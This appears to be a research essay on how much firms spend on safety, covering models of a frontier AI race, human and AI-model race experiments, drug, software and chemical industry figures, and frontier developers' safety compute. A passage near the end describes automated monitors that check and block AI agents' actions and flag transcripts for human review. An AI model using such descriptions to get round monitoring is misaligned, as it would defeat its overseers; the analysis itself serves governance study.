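Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three labs quantitatively. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, with shares of 45, 50 and 5 percent at full speed. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future earnings of all three. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so a slower race is safer in the baseline.

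Two forces make the labs race, and they are easiest to see in a lab's decision whether to take one more month. Suppose the total hazard over the period would fall by *V* if all three labs took the extra month. If only one lab takes it, the hazard falls by a third of *V*, because each lab produces a third of the hazard. The delay lowers that lab's expected payoff by about 0.25 percent because its money arrives later, and by another 2.5 percent because rivals become more likely to win the prize. The lab accepts the delay only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75 percent, so *V* must be at least about 8.3 percent.

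A common rule that slows all three labs removes both forces. The labs then count the whole of *V*, no lab's chance of winning the prize changes, and the only remaining loss from waiting is the 0.25 percent. When the labs are racing, they will wait another month only if it reduces the hazard by 33 times as much as they would require under the common rule.

| Situation | Smallest *V* that justifies another month | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
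|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race for the prize, but each counts all the hazard it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Nobody gains a prize by being early, but each lab counts a third of its hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting the 3.1 percent into the paper's formula for arrival dates.)

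The share of the problem that the contest explains depends on whether it is removed first or last. Removing it first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the level under the common rule. If each lab already counts all the hazard it creates, removing the contest closes only the last 39 percent. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects. A lab that bears a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including the prize.

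Gan states clearly that these are scenario values, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of advanced AI. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The first row of the table is therefore an input, and only the other rows are results. Those results depend on further assumptions about the size of the prize, the discount rate and how quickly safety knowledge grows.

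The assumption about safety knowledge probably matters most. In the baseline, half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute and builds up over time at the same rate whether models are primitive or advanced, so waiting adds a lot of safety knowledge. If researchers can't study the most dangerous behaviour until they have a model that shows it, several extra years with weaker models would achieve much less. The common rule also nearly halts research at first, and it later allows a good deal only because compute doubles every six months. By month 69, the 0.06 percent would be more than three times the compute that racing labs used for capability research at the start.

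If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule would reduce it to 3.8 percent, and the contest would explain 44 percent of the gap on average. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, 50 percent research is not an equilibrium, however strong the contest is. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, but the surveys ask about a broader question than a race at full speed.

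Gan's most important result for safety budgets is that requiring every lab to put 25 percent of its compute into safety research, instead of 5, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety research and a common rule on the pace of development, the chance is 4.1 percent. The requirement alone helps less partly because safer development makes speed more attractive, and the labs respond by putting all their remaining compute, 75 percent of the total, into capability research. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive in the model, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

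The labs in that example leave no compute for customers because the model leaves out what customers pay during the race. Real companies need that revenue, so they might speed up less, and a requirement to do more safety research might achieve more than the model predicts. The omission also means the model can't explain why a company's safety share is low. In the model, a lab that was free to choose would move its customers' compute into safety, since serving customers earns it nothing.

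In the model, the chance of catastrophe is higher when more labs compete. With two labs, each puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research and the chance is 53 percent. With four or five, each puts in the maximum of 95 percent and the chance is 81 percent. A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk, but much less than a rule for all labs would. If one lab adopts the pace that the rule would set, its rivals cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is about 27 percent of the reduction that the rule would bring. For similar reasons, Gan expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

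The common rule maximizes the labs' combined earnings. It leaves out the losses a catastrophe would cause everyone else and the benefits people would get from having better AI sooner, so the best pace for society could be slower or faster than the pace under this rule.

### How much society should spend

None of these models shows how large a safety budget should be. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Jones values each death avoided at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year.

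That calculation estimates what removing the risk would be worth, but the right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money would remove. If spending 5 percent of GDP reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, most of the money would be wasted. Jones therefore builds a second model in which the effectiveness of spending varies. In most of the cases considered, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the US economy, that would be $300 billion a year. Corporate budgets fall short of this figure partly because of the externality in the basic economic model, since no company could collect what the whole population would be willing to pay for its own safety.

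Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers a regulator that wants one lab to do more safety research and must take the compute from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but keeps new capabilities on schedule. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available once the research is finished.

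Whether taking compute from customers or from capability research causes the smaller loss depends on how much of the compute later released by that research could go to customers. In the baseline, customers should give up compute if they would receive more than about 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period, because they would then lose a lot from delay. Below that share, capability research should give up compute as well. The answer also depends on how much compute initially goes into research. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With that split, taking compute from capability research causes the smaller loss even if customers could use everything it released.

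In the baseline scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the lab spends relatively more of the freed compute early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the starting risk is lower. Gan also tested rules that slowed capability research as well, and the best of these did less than one percentage point better. These figures come from the same worked example as the race model, so they are also scenario values, and they describe a single regulated lab without rivals.

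Devoting compute to safety research early is more useful because the knowledge lasts. What researchers learn in the first month makes every later model safer, while a discovery in the last month protects against only the little danger that remains. Compute is also less valuable to customers early on, when models are weaker, so they lose less when some of it goes to safety. In some models of economic growth, society instead shifts resources toward safety as it gets richer. Gan gets a different answer partly by assuming that learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety, regardless of the total. If safety researchers need a large amount of compute, rather than a large share, waiting until the lab has more would look better.

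### People and AI models in simplified races

The models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did.

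The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, or the two players split it if they were tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

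These rules gave players a strong incentive to take a small risk. If both players chose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each got half the prize. If one of them instead chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize, with a 10 percent chance of a setback even in the group with the highest maximum risk. If both always chose Unsafe in that group, each had a 90 percent chance of losing everything.

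From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted less Unsafe play at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They also predicted that participants' attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but it had no significant effect.

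The higher rate in the 10 percent group is harder to interpret. The researchers added this group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. In an analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

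Fernández Domingos and Han got their more interesting results from analyses they had not planned in advance. In one of them, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had just done so. A different statistical model gave a smaller effect that narrowly missed significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in the other. The pattern disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe.

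Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven AI models and collected 60 sets of choices from each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33. Most models also played in a narrow range of ways. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven common patterns, people's games covered all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

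A model may rarely play Unsafe because it misunderstands the game rather than because it is careful. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22.2 percent of the time and an expected payoff only 16.7 percent. Replacing the words Safe and Unsafe with arbitrary letters could also change its play. The researchers didn't give the seven models in the main comparison the same full test. In separate races with three to five players, when GPT-5-nano was behind, it took more risk under some descriptions of the executive it was playing and less under others.

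The human experiment is better evidence about how people respond to rivals, but we can learn little from it about how much competition reduces safety. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. Setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game left out the most important reason to expect companies to underinvest, which is that much of the harm falls on other people.

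Companies also face a different kind of decision from the participants, who pressed one of two buttons with a few pounds at stake. A developer decides how many researchers and chips to assign to work with uncertain results, and its investors, staff, customers and regulators all influence that decision. Neither experiment included any research, so neither can show whether a company that falls behind would cut its safety research, its routine testing or something else. Finding out would require records of what companies spent before and after a rival pulled ahead.

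## What drug, software and chemical companies spend on safety

Drug, software and chemical companies have sold risky products for decades, so their budgets could help show what a normal level of safety research is, but the published figures are of limited use. Drug companies break down their research spending by stage of development rather than by purpose. Most software figures cover security departments, and most chemical figures cover pollution control, where companies spend mainly on running equipment and meeting legal requirements.

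### Drug companies

PhRMA, the trade association for large drug companies in the US, asks its members each year how much they spend on each stage of R&D. In 2021 they spent $102.3 billion on R&D, or 21.2 percent of sales (PhRMA 2022). *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (EFPIA 2026), published by PhRMA's European counterpart, reproduces the breakdown by stage for 2024.

| Stage | What companies do | Share of R&D, 2021 | Share of R&D, 2024 |
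|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Test a new compound before giving it to people | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Phase 1 | Try different doses in a small group, mainly to check safety | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Phase 2 | Look for biological activity and side effects in patients | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Phase 3 | Run large trials, mainly of effectiveness | 28.7% | 27.4% |
| Approval | Take the application through to the regulator's decision | 4.9% | 2.7% |
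| Phase 4 | Do any further research once the drug is on sale | 12.9% | 7.7% |
| Uncategorized | | 18.2% | 30.0% |

A low estimate of drug companies' spending on safety research includes only phase 1 and phase 4 trials, which look mainly for harm. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021) describes phase 1 trials as human-safety trials and phase 4 trials as a search for side effects that earlier trials missed. These two phases made up 21.9 percent of R&D spending in 2021 and 14.7 percent in 2024. A high estimate adds preclinical work and phases 2 and 3, because they test safety as well as effectiveness, which brings the share to 76.9 percent in 2021 and 67.3 percent in 2024.

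The true share spent on safety depends mostly on how much of the cost of phase 2 and 3 trials counts as safety spending. Each 10 percent of that cost adds about 3.8 percentage points to the low count for 2024. If the right fraction were 30 percent, as in the invented trial where $30 million of the $100 million cost went to catching rarer harms, the total would be 26 percent.

The low count could still be too high, because companies sometimes run phase 4 trials for marketing, to show that their drug is better than a rival's. If half of the phase 4 money in 2024 went to such trials, the low count would fall to about 11 percent. EFPIA labels the phase 4 spending "pharmacovigilance" (monitoring side effects), but PhRMA's definition covers any research after a drug goes on sale.

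Companies left much more of their spending uncategorized in 2024, so we also can't conclude from the table that they cut phase 4 research by 40 percent. Phase 4 still fell from 15.8 to 11.0 percent of the spending they did classify, but the two figures cover different members, since AbbVie and Teva left the association in between.

The survey doesn't list spending on toxicology, the study of how a compound poisons the body, separately. The best available estimate comes from a 2010 model of the cost of a new drug by Steven Paul and colleagues. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* reports that they put the total at $873 million per new drug, including $281 million for discovery and preclinical work. In their model, about $62 million of that $281 million, or 7 percent of the total, went to the last stage before human trials, when companies do their main toxicity studies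 in animals. The 7 percent is only a rough guide, because that stage includes some other work and companies also screen for toxicity earlier. Adding it to the low count for 2024 would give a little over a fifth of R&D.

Estimates of preclinical spending differ a lot. The Congressional Budget Office cites a study in which large companies spent 31 percent of their R&D money on preclinical work, about twice the share in PhRMA's survey. PhRMA starts the preclinical stage when a company first makes the compound, so earlier research may well be counted in the uncategorized row. Estimates for clinical trials agree more closely. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reviewed the few studies that break costs down and found that clinical development made up 50 to 58 percent, compared with 49.2 percent in PhRMA's 2021 data.

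Spending on failed drugs is hard to classify. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* that developing a new drug cost $172.7 million on average, or $515.8 million including failed drugs (neither figure includes the cost of capital). About two thirds of the money therefore goes to drugs that fail. Some fail because they turn out to be toxic, and the trials that reveal this protect the public. But companies run those trials in the hope of selling the drug, so under a rule that classifies spending by its main purpose, most of the cost isn't safety research.

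The survey doesn't list routine monitoring of side effects separately either. Much of it is collecting reports from doctors and patients and sending them to regulators, which is a legal duty and not research. For individual drugs, outsiders usually can't see even the total cost of R&D. *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* covered only 63 of the 355 drugs approved in the US from 2009 to 2018, because companies had published no usable data on the rest.

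Drug companies spend a lot on testing whether their products cause harm. In 2021, this spending was 4.6 percent of their sales by the low estimate and 16.3 percent by the high one. But regulators require most of this testing before a company can sell a drug, so we can't infer much from these figures about what drug companies would spend by choice.

### Security budgets and security staff

Companies publish a good deal about security spending, but usually about protecting their own computers. The research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 587 security executives for IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025). Security's share of IT spending rose from 8.6 percent in 2020 to 11.9 percent in 2024, then fell to 10.9 percent in 2025. Security budgets grew by 4 percent in 2025, down from 8 percent the year before (Hildreth, 2025, *IANS Research and Artico Search Release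 Security Budget Benchmark Report*). IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), which covers 355 security chiefs at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, also reported slower budget growth than in the previous year.

Other surveys give different numbers. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports on a 2026 survey by RH-ISAC, a security network for retailers and hospitality companies, in which security took 5.8 percent of the IT budget. But the same survey puts security at 0.75 percent of revenue and IT at 3.9 percent, which would make security about 19 percent of IT spending. Probably different companies answered different questions, or averaging their ratios distorted the result. Either way, a percentage from a single survey is not very reliable.

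The more serious problem is that IT security budgets don't measure spending on security research. A hotel chain that buys a firewall to protect its booking system is not doing research. Even at a software company, the IT budget mainly covers the staff's own laptops and networks, while the engineers who make the product secure usually work in R&D. The company could spend 11 percent of its IT budget on security without doing any security research.

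The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) studies come closer, because they examine how companies secure the software they build. Assessors visit companies that run a software security programme and count the staff in its central group. In an early round with 26 firms, the group averaged 1.13 percent of the number of developers, according to InformIT. By 2019 there was one security specialist for every 73 developers, or about 1.4 percent, according to Security Boulevard's *[Infographic] BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019). The previous round found one for every 75.

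The ratio varied widely between firms, from 0.03 percent to 16.7 percent in one round with 78 firms. Companies choose whether to take part, and those with no security programme have little reason to, so the typical software company probably has proportionally fewer specialists than the average participant.

Synopsys, which ran the study for several years, reports a much higher ratio for the more recent BSIMM15, saying that its 121 organizations had 11,100 security professionals helping 270,000 developers, or one for every 24. That is 92 people per organization, compared with an average group of 13.1 in 2019, so the newer figure probably includes people outside the central group, perhaps developers who do security work part-time. It is therefore weak evidence that companies tripled their security staff in a few years.

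These groups mostly review code, train developers, check suppliers and respond to incidents, rather than do research. Some of the recent growth is in compliance. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* notes that more companies now list the components in their software, and attributes this to US government requirements. The staffing ratio also leaves out researchers elsewhere in a company who invent new forms of encryption or ways of finding bugs, so it isn't an upper limit on security research.

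### Open-source software and Heartbleed

Much commercial software contains open-source code, which is free to use and often written by volunteers or other companies' employees. In 2020 the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers surveyed nearly 1,200 contributors to such projects. On average, they spent 2.27 percent of their contribution time responding to security issues, or about 14 minutes in every ten hours. They had little desire to spend more, and one called security a "soul-withering chore".

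The question was about responding to security issues, so it probably missed time contributors spent writing careful code to avoid them. A 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid people to maintain open-source projects, found a higher figure. Maintainers spent 11 percent of their time on security, up from 4 percent in 2021. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, since a maintainer is responsible for a whole project and will see more of its security problems than an occasional contributor.

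The best-known case of neglect is OpenSSL, a free code library that encrypts internet traffic. In 2014, about two thirds of active websites ran on web server programs that commonly used it. In April of that year, Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote that its foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. The foundation also sold support contracts and consulting, but its income had never reached $1 million in a year. It had one full-time developer, and Marquess thought it needed at least six.

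Heartbleed, the flaw that made OpenSSL famous, was simple. Two computers with an encrypted connection can check that it is still open by exchanging a short message called a heartbeat. One computer sends some text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length, so an attacker could send one character, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive that character followed by other data from the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's secret key. OpenSSL's developers released the faulty code in March 2012, and the public learned of it in April 2014.

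A Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw in OpenSSL. Codenomicon found it while improving one of its testing tools, and building a better tool for finding unknown flaws can count as security research. But OpenSSL mostly needed more people for the routine work of reading code before releasing it.

A rough calculation suggests that the spending was too low. Suppose five more developers would have cost $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure. The trade magazine *eWeek* guessed that Heartbleed cost at least $500 million to clean up. At that figure, the developers would have been worth hiring if they lowered the annual chance of such a flaw by at least 0.2 percentage points. The cleanup figure could easily be several times too high or too low, but even if it were five times too high, the developers would have been worth hiring if they lowered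 the annual chance by at least one percentage point.

OpenSSL also fits the theory of spillovers unusually well. Thousands of companies benefited from the code, but none owned it, and each could leave its upkeep to the others. Within weeks of the disclosure of the Heartbleed bug, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and about ten other organizations each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to neglected open-source projects, and the fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The amounts were trivial for these companies, so lack of money can't explain why they hadn't paid earlier. But OpenSSL is well known because it failed, and it would take a survey of similar projects to show how typical its finances were.

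### Chemical companies

The main American figures for the chemical industry measure spending on pollution control. The US Census Bureau surveyed manufacturers about this spending almost every year from 1973 to 1994, and again in 1999 and 2005. In 2005, all manufacturers together spent $20.7 billion on operating costs for pollution control, about 0.4 percent of the value of the goods they shipped. They also spent $5.9 billion on new equipment, but adding the two figures would count some equipment twice because the operating costs include depreciation. Chemical plants were among the largest spenders, so their percentage was probably higher.

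This spending covers compliance and day-to-day operation, such as electricity to run a filter or a contractor to remove waste. It would be just as high if nobody had studied pollution for 20 years. Little of it goes toward preventing the accidents people fear most at a chemical plant. The Census Bureau asked about air pollution, water pollution and solid waste, so a company that redesigned a reactor to prevent an explosion would have had no reason to include the cost.

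A National Science Foundation series is closer to what we want. The foundation asked companies how much of their R&D went to pollution abatement, which separates research from the cost of running equipment. But the series is too old to describe companies today, and it too covers only pollution, so it would mostly leave out research into explosions or into chemicals that harm the workers who handle them.

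Figures from trade associations tend to combine many kinds of spending. The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical companies, has said that its members spent more than $14 billion on security after the attacks of September 2001. That money went largely to protecting sites and shipments, so the figure doesn't show how much the companies spent on research.

Chemical companies spend little on research of any kind relative to their sales. According to EFPIA, which uses the European Commission's figures for the world's 2,000 largest corporate investors in R&D, chemical companies spent 2.3 percent of sales on all R&D in 2024, compared with 13.4 percent for health companies. At 2.3 percent, a chemical company with $1 billion in sales would spend about $23 million on all its research. A PhRMA member with the same sales would have spent about $46 million on phase 1 and phase 4 trials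 alone in 2021. Chemical companies therefore almost certainly spend a smaller share of sales on safety research than drug companies do, even if safety research is a large share of their R&D.

A chemical company can spend less on safety research than a drug company without spending too little. Safety research on a new drug usually has to start from scratch, because the drug is a new substance that people will swallow. A chemical company that has made the same solvent for 40 years can rely on what it and others already know, and its next dollar may do more good replacing old valves than paying for more research.

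### The figures side by side

| Industry | Figure | Year | Source | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, low count | 21.9%; 14.7% | 2021; 2024 | PhRMA; EFPIA | Phase 1 and phase 4 trials | All R&D spending |
| Drugs, high count | 76.9%; 67.3% | 2021; 2024 | PhRMA; EFPIA | Preclinical work and all trials | All R&D spending |
| Drugs, toxicology | About 7% | 2010 | Paul and colleagues | Last stage before human trials | R&D cost per new drug |
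| Software users | 10.9% | 2025 | IANS | All security spending | IT spending |
| Retail and hospitality | 5.8% | 2025 | RH-ISAC | All security spending | IT budget |
| Software makers | 1.4% | 2019 | BSIMM10 | Staff in the central software security group | Number of developers |
| Open-source contributors | 2.27% | 2020 | Linux Foundation and Harvard | Time responding to security issues | Time spent contributing |
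| Open-source maintainers | 11% | 2024 | Tidelift | Time on security | Time spent maintaining |
| All manufacturing | 0.4% | 2005 | Census Bureau | Operating costs of pollution control | Value of shipments |
| Chemicals | 2.3% | 2024 | EFPIA | All R&D, for any purpose | Sales |

The percentages in the second column have different denominators, so they can't be used to rank the industries. Only the drug rows are percentages of R&D, so they give some indication of safety's share of it, but the software and chemical rows don't. Readers can't interpret a claim that an industry "spends 10 percent on safety" without knowing what the 10 percent includes and what it is a percentage of.

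### Does private research fall short?

None of these figures can show whether companies spend too little. Economists have studied that question by comparing what research earns the company that does it with what it is worth to everyone.

In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen published a study of how companies' research affects other companies, using two decades of data on a large sample of US companies. A company's research can help others that learn from it and hurt competitors that lose customers to its better products. To separate the two effects, they measured how much companies overlapped in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the products they sold. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on similar technology but sold different products, so Intel could learn from IBM's research without losing many sales to it. IBM and Apple both sold personal computers,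 so Apple could learn from IBM's research but also lose sales to it.

A promising new technology might raise research and sales at many companies at once, so a simple comparison could still mislead. The three economists therefore used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. They estimated that an extra $100 of accumulated research raised output across all companies by about $55 a year, while the company that paid for it gained about $21. The benefit to others was much larger than the business taken from rivals, so companies did too little research overall. Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 and found a wider gap, with a social return of about 58 percent and a private return of about 14 percent.

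This is good evidence that spillovers are large in practice, and safety findings should often spill over too. In an example from the Congressional Budget Office, once one company identifies a target in the body that a drug could act on, rivals can use it too. A company that found out why a whole class of drugs damages the heart might find it even harder to keep that finding to itself.

The estimates are much weaker evidence about the balance between safety and capability research. If both kinds of research spill over equally, companies will do too little of both, but the share that goes to safety could still be right. The economists also measured benefits through companies' output, which mostly doesn't reflect prevented explosions or poisonings, so the estimates leave out the main benefit of safety research.

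These studies also leave out the harm that capability research can do. Suppose each $100 of research on a dangerous product creates $40 a year in expected harm to strangers (an invented figure). The social return then falls from $55 to $15, which is less than the company's own $21, so the company is doing too much of that research. A general subsidy for R&D would make this worse. The case for supporting safety research in particular has to rest on the harm that companies don't pay for, which the studies didn't measure.

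Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) studied research that takes a long time to pay off. A US patent usually expires 20 years after a company applies for it, and drug companies usually apply before they start clinical trials. A longer trial therefore leaves fewer years of protected sales. The law lets companies recover only part of the lost time, up to five years.

Cancer is a good test because trials take much longer when patients are expected to live longer. In one trial for advanced prostate cancer, researchers followed the typical patient for about 13 months to show that a drug extended life. In a trial for prostate cancer that hadn't spread, researchers needed to follow the typical patient for about nine years. Budish, Roin and Williams compared many types and stages of cancer and found that companies ran fewer trials for those where patients survived longer, even though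 a good treatment might give those patients more years of life.

Two findings make it less convincing to explain this pattern by saying that treatment for early cancers is harder to improve, or that patients with late cancers are more eager to try something new. First, long survival didn't discourage research in the same way in blood cancers. Regulators there often accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as a blood count that stands in for survival, so trials can be short even when patients are expected to live a long time. Second, the pattern was stronger for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones, as one would expect if the private incentive to finish early were the cause.

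Budish, Roin and Williams estimated that American patients diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. Valued at $100,000 each, those years are worth $89 billion. The estimate assumes that the missing trials would have been about as productive as the ones companies did run. Nobody can check that assumption, so the estimate deserves less confidence than the pattern itself.

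This study bears more directly on safety research, because the benefits of safety research often arrive late. A drug that causes cancer after 15 years is hard to catch in a three-year trial, and a company that runs a longer trial loses years of sales. But the cancer study examined which treatments companies develop, not how carefully they check them. Developing a new treatment at least gives a company something to sell, while 15 years of looking for harm may give it only a reason to stop selling, which suggests the shortfall could be larger for safety. Patents contribute much less to the problem for software or an old chemical plant, where delay discourages research mainly because managers are impatient or expect to leave.

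The result for blood cancers also suggests a possible remedy, which is to find early signs of harm so that companies learn sooner whether a product is dangerous. Doctors can already detect some liver damage from a blood test long before the liver fails. But someone has to show that each new sign is reliable, and once one company has done so, its rivals can use the sign too.

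## What frontier AI developers spend on safety

Frontier AI developers rarely publish what they spend on safety. The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which used about 6 percent of its AI research compute for safety research from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to IT之家. In AI-driven research, where AI does much of the work, safety's share was about 12 percent.

The two percentages imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the research compute, because 12 percent of any larger share would exceed 6 percent of the total. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining compute was only about 4 percent. That share may be lower because the remainder includes large training runs, which use enormous amounts of compute and mostly advance capabilities.

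### How Anthropic counted

Anthropic left out work that advances both safety and capability, so a training method that made a model more honest and better at programming would not count toward the safety share. The company also left out the compute for safety classifiers, which are programs that check a model's conversations for misuse. That makes sense for a measure of research, because running an existing classifier is day-to-day security.

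These rules can change the result a lot. If another 10 percent of research compute went to mixed work and half of that counted as safety research (both figures are invented), the safety share of compute would rise from 6 to 11 percent. In the example breakdown that Dean and Larsen use to illustrate their proposal, classifiers take 4 percent of a company's compute, the same as all its safety research, so counting them too would also raise the safety share from about 6 to about 11 percent.

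Anthropic calls its figure conservative, which is fair given what it left out. But the company decided which projects counted as safety research, and an outsider might have classified some of them differently. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several independent organizations monitor such measurements from inside the company. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that all frontier developers regularly report their compute use and let outside auditors check it.

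One week of data can't show whether the safety share is rising or falling. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute every week and other research normally uses 94. The safety share would fall to 3 percent in a week when a large training run doubled total compute, and rise to 12 percent in a week when the total halved. Research at Anthropic is also changing fast. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and about 26 percent in August, so a safety share from July may already be out of date.

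The compute share can also understate the safety effort, as Anthropic has cautioned. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them in safety, and each safety researcher uses a quarter as much compute as each of the others. Safety then has 20 percent of the staff but only about 6 percent of the compute. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's 6 percent reflects a large safety team that uses little compute per person or a small team.

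Anthropic tracks compute partly because outsiders can check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An auditor can count the hours a chip runs more easily than the hours a researcher spends thinking about safety. Compute may also become a better measure of effort as AI does more of the research, because AI systems use compute to do their work.

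Some of Anthropic's other safety work is too routine to count as research. In August 2026, an automatic system checked more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what the agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of the most serious. This work could prevent a disaster, but a company could do a lot of it without learning how to build a safer model.

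### What the other developers publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, don't appear to have published a comparable figure. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research over four years, but the pledge isn't evidence of what it spent.

Outsiders know a little more about total research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on it at about $5 billion in 2024. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, not counting hardware it owned. These totals don't separate safety research from other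 research.

AI companies differ so much in size that the percentage they spend on safety can be a poor guide to the amount. If Z.ai had put half of its research compute into safety, it would have spent $108 million. OpenAI would have spent almost three times as much by putting in only 6 percent of its own.

The share of compute spending that goes to safety also depends on the denominator. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million, went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, training data generation and models it never released. If OpenAI had spent $300 million on safety compute, that would have been 6 percent of its research compute spending but 60 percent of the cost of its final training runs. Both figures would be accurate, so a company could look more careful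 by reporting the second.

Anthropic may not be typical of the industry. It is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before a planned public share offering. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives them some legal room to fund safety research that doesn't pay for itself, but it doesn't set an amount. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company used the filing to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

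### Counting people and papers

Staff counts would help interpret the compute figure, but developers don't regularly publish those either. The best-known number for OpenAI comes from a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AGI and that departures had cut the number to about 16. This count is more than two years old and probably leaves out people who worked on more immediate problems, such as stopping a model from helping with cyberattacks.

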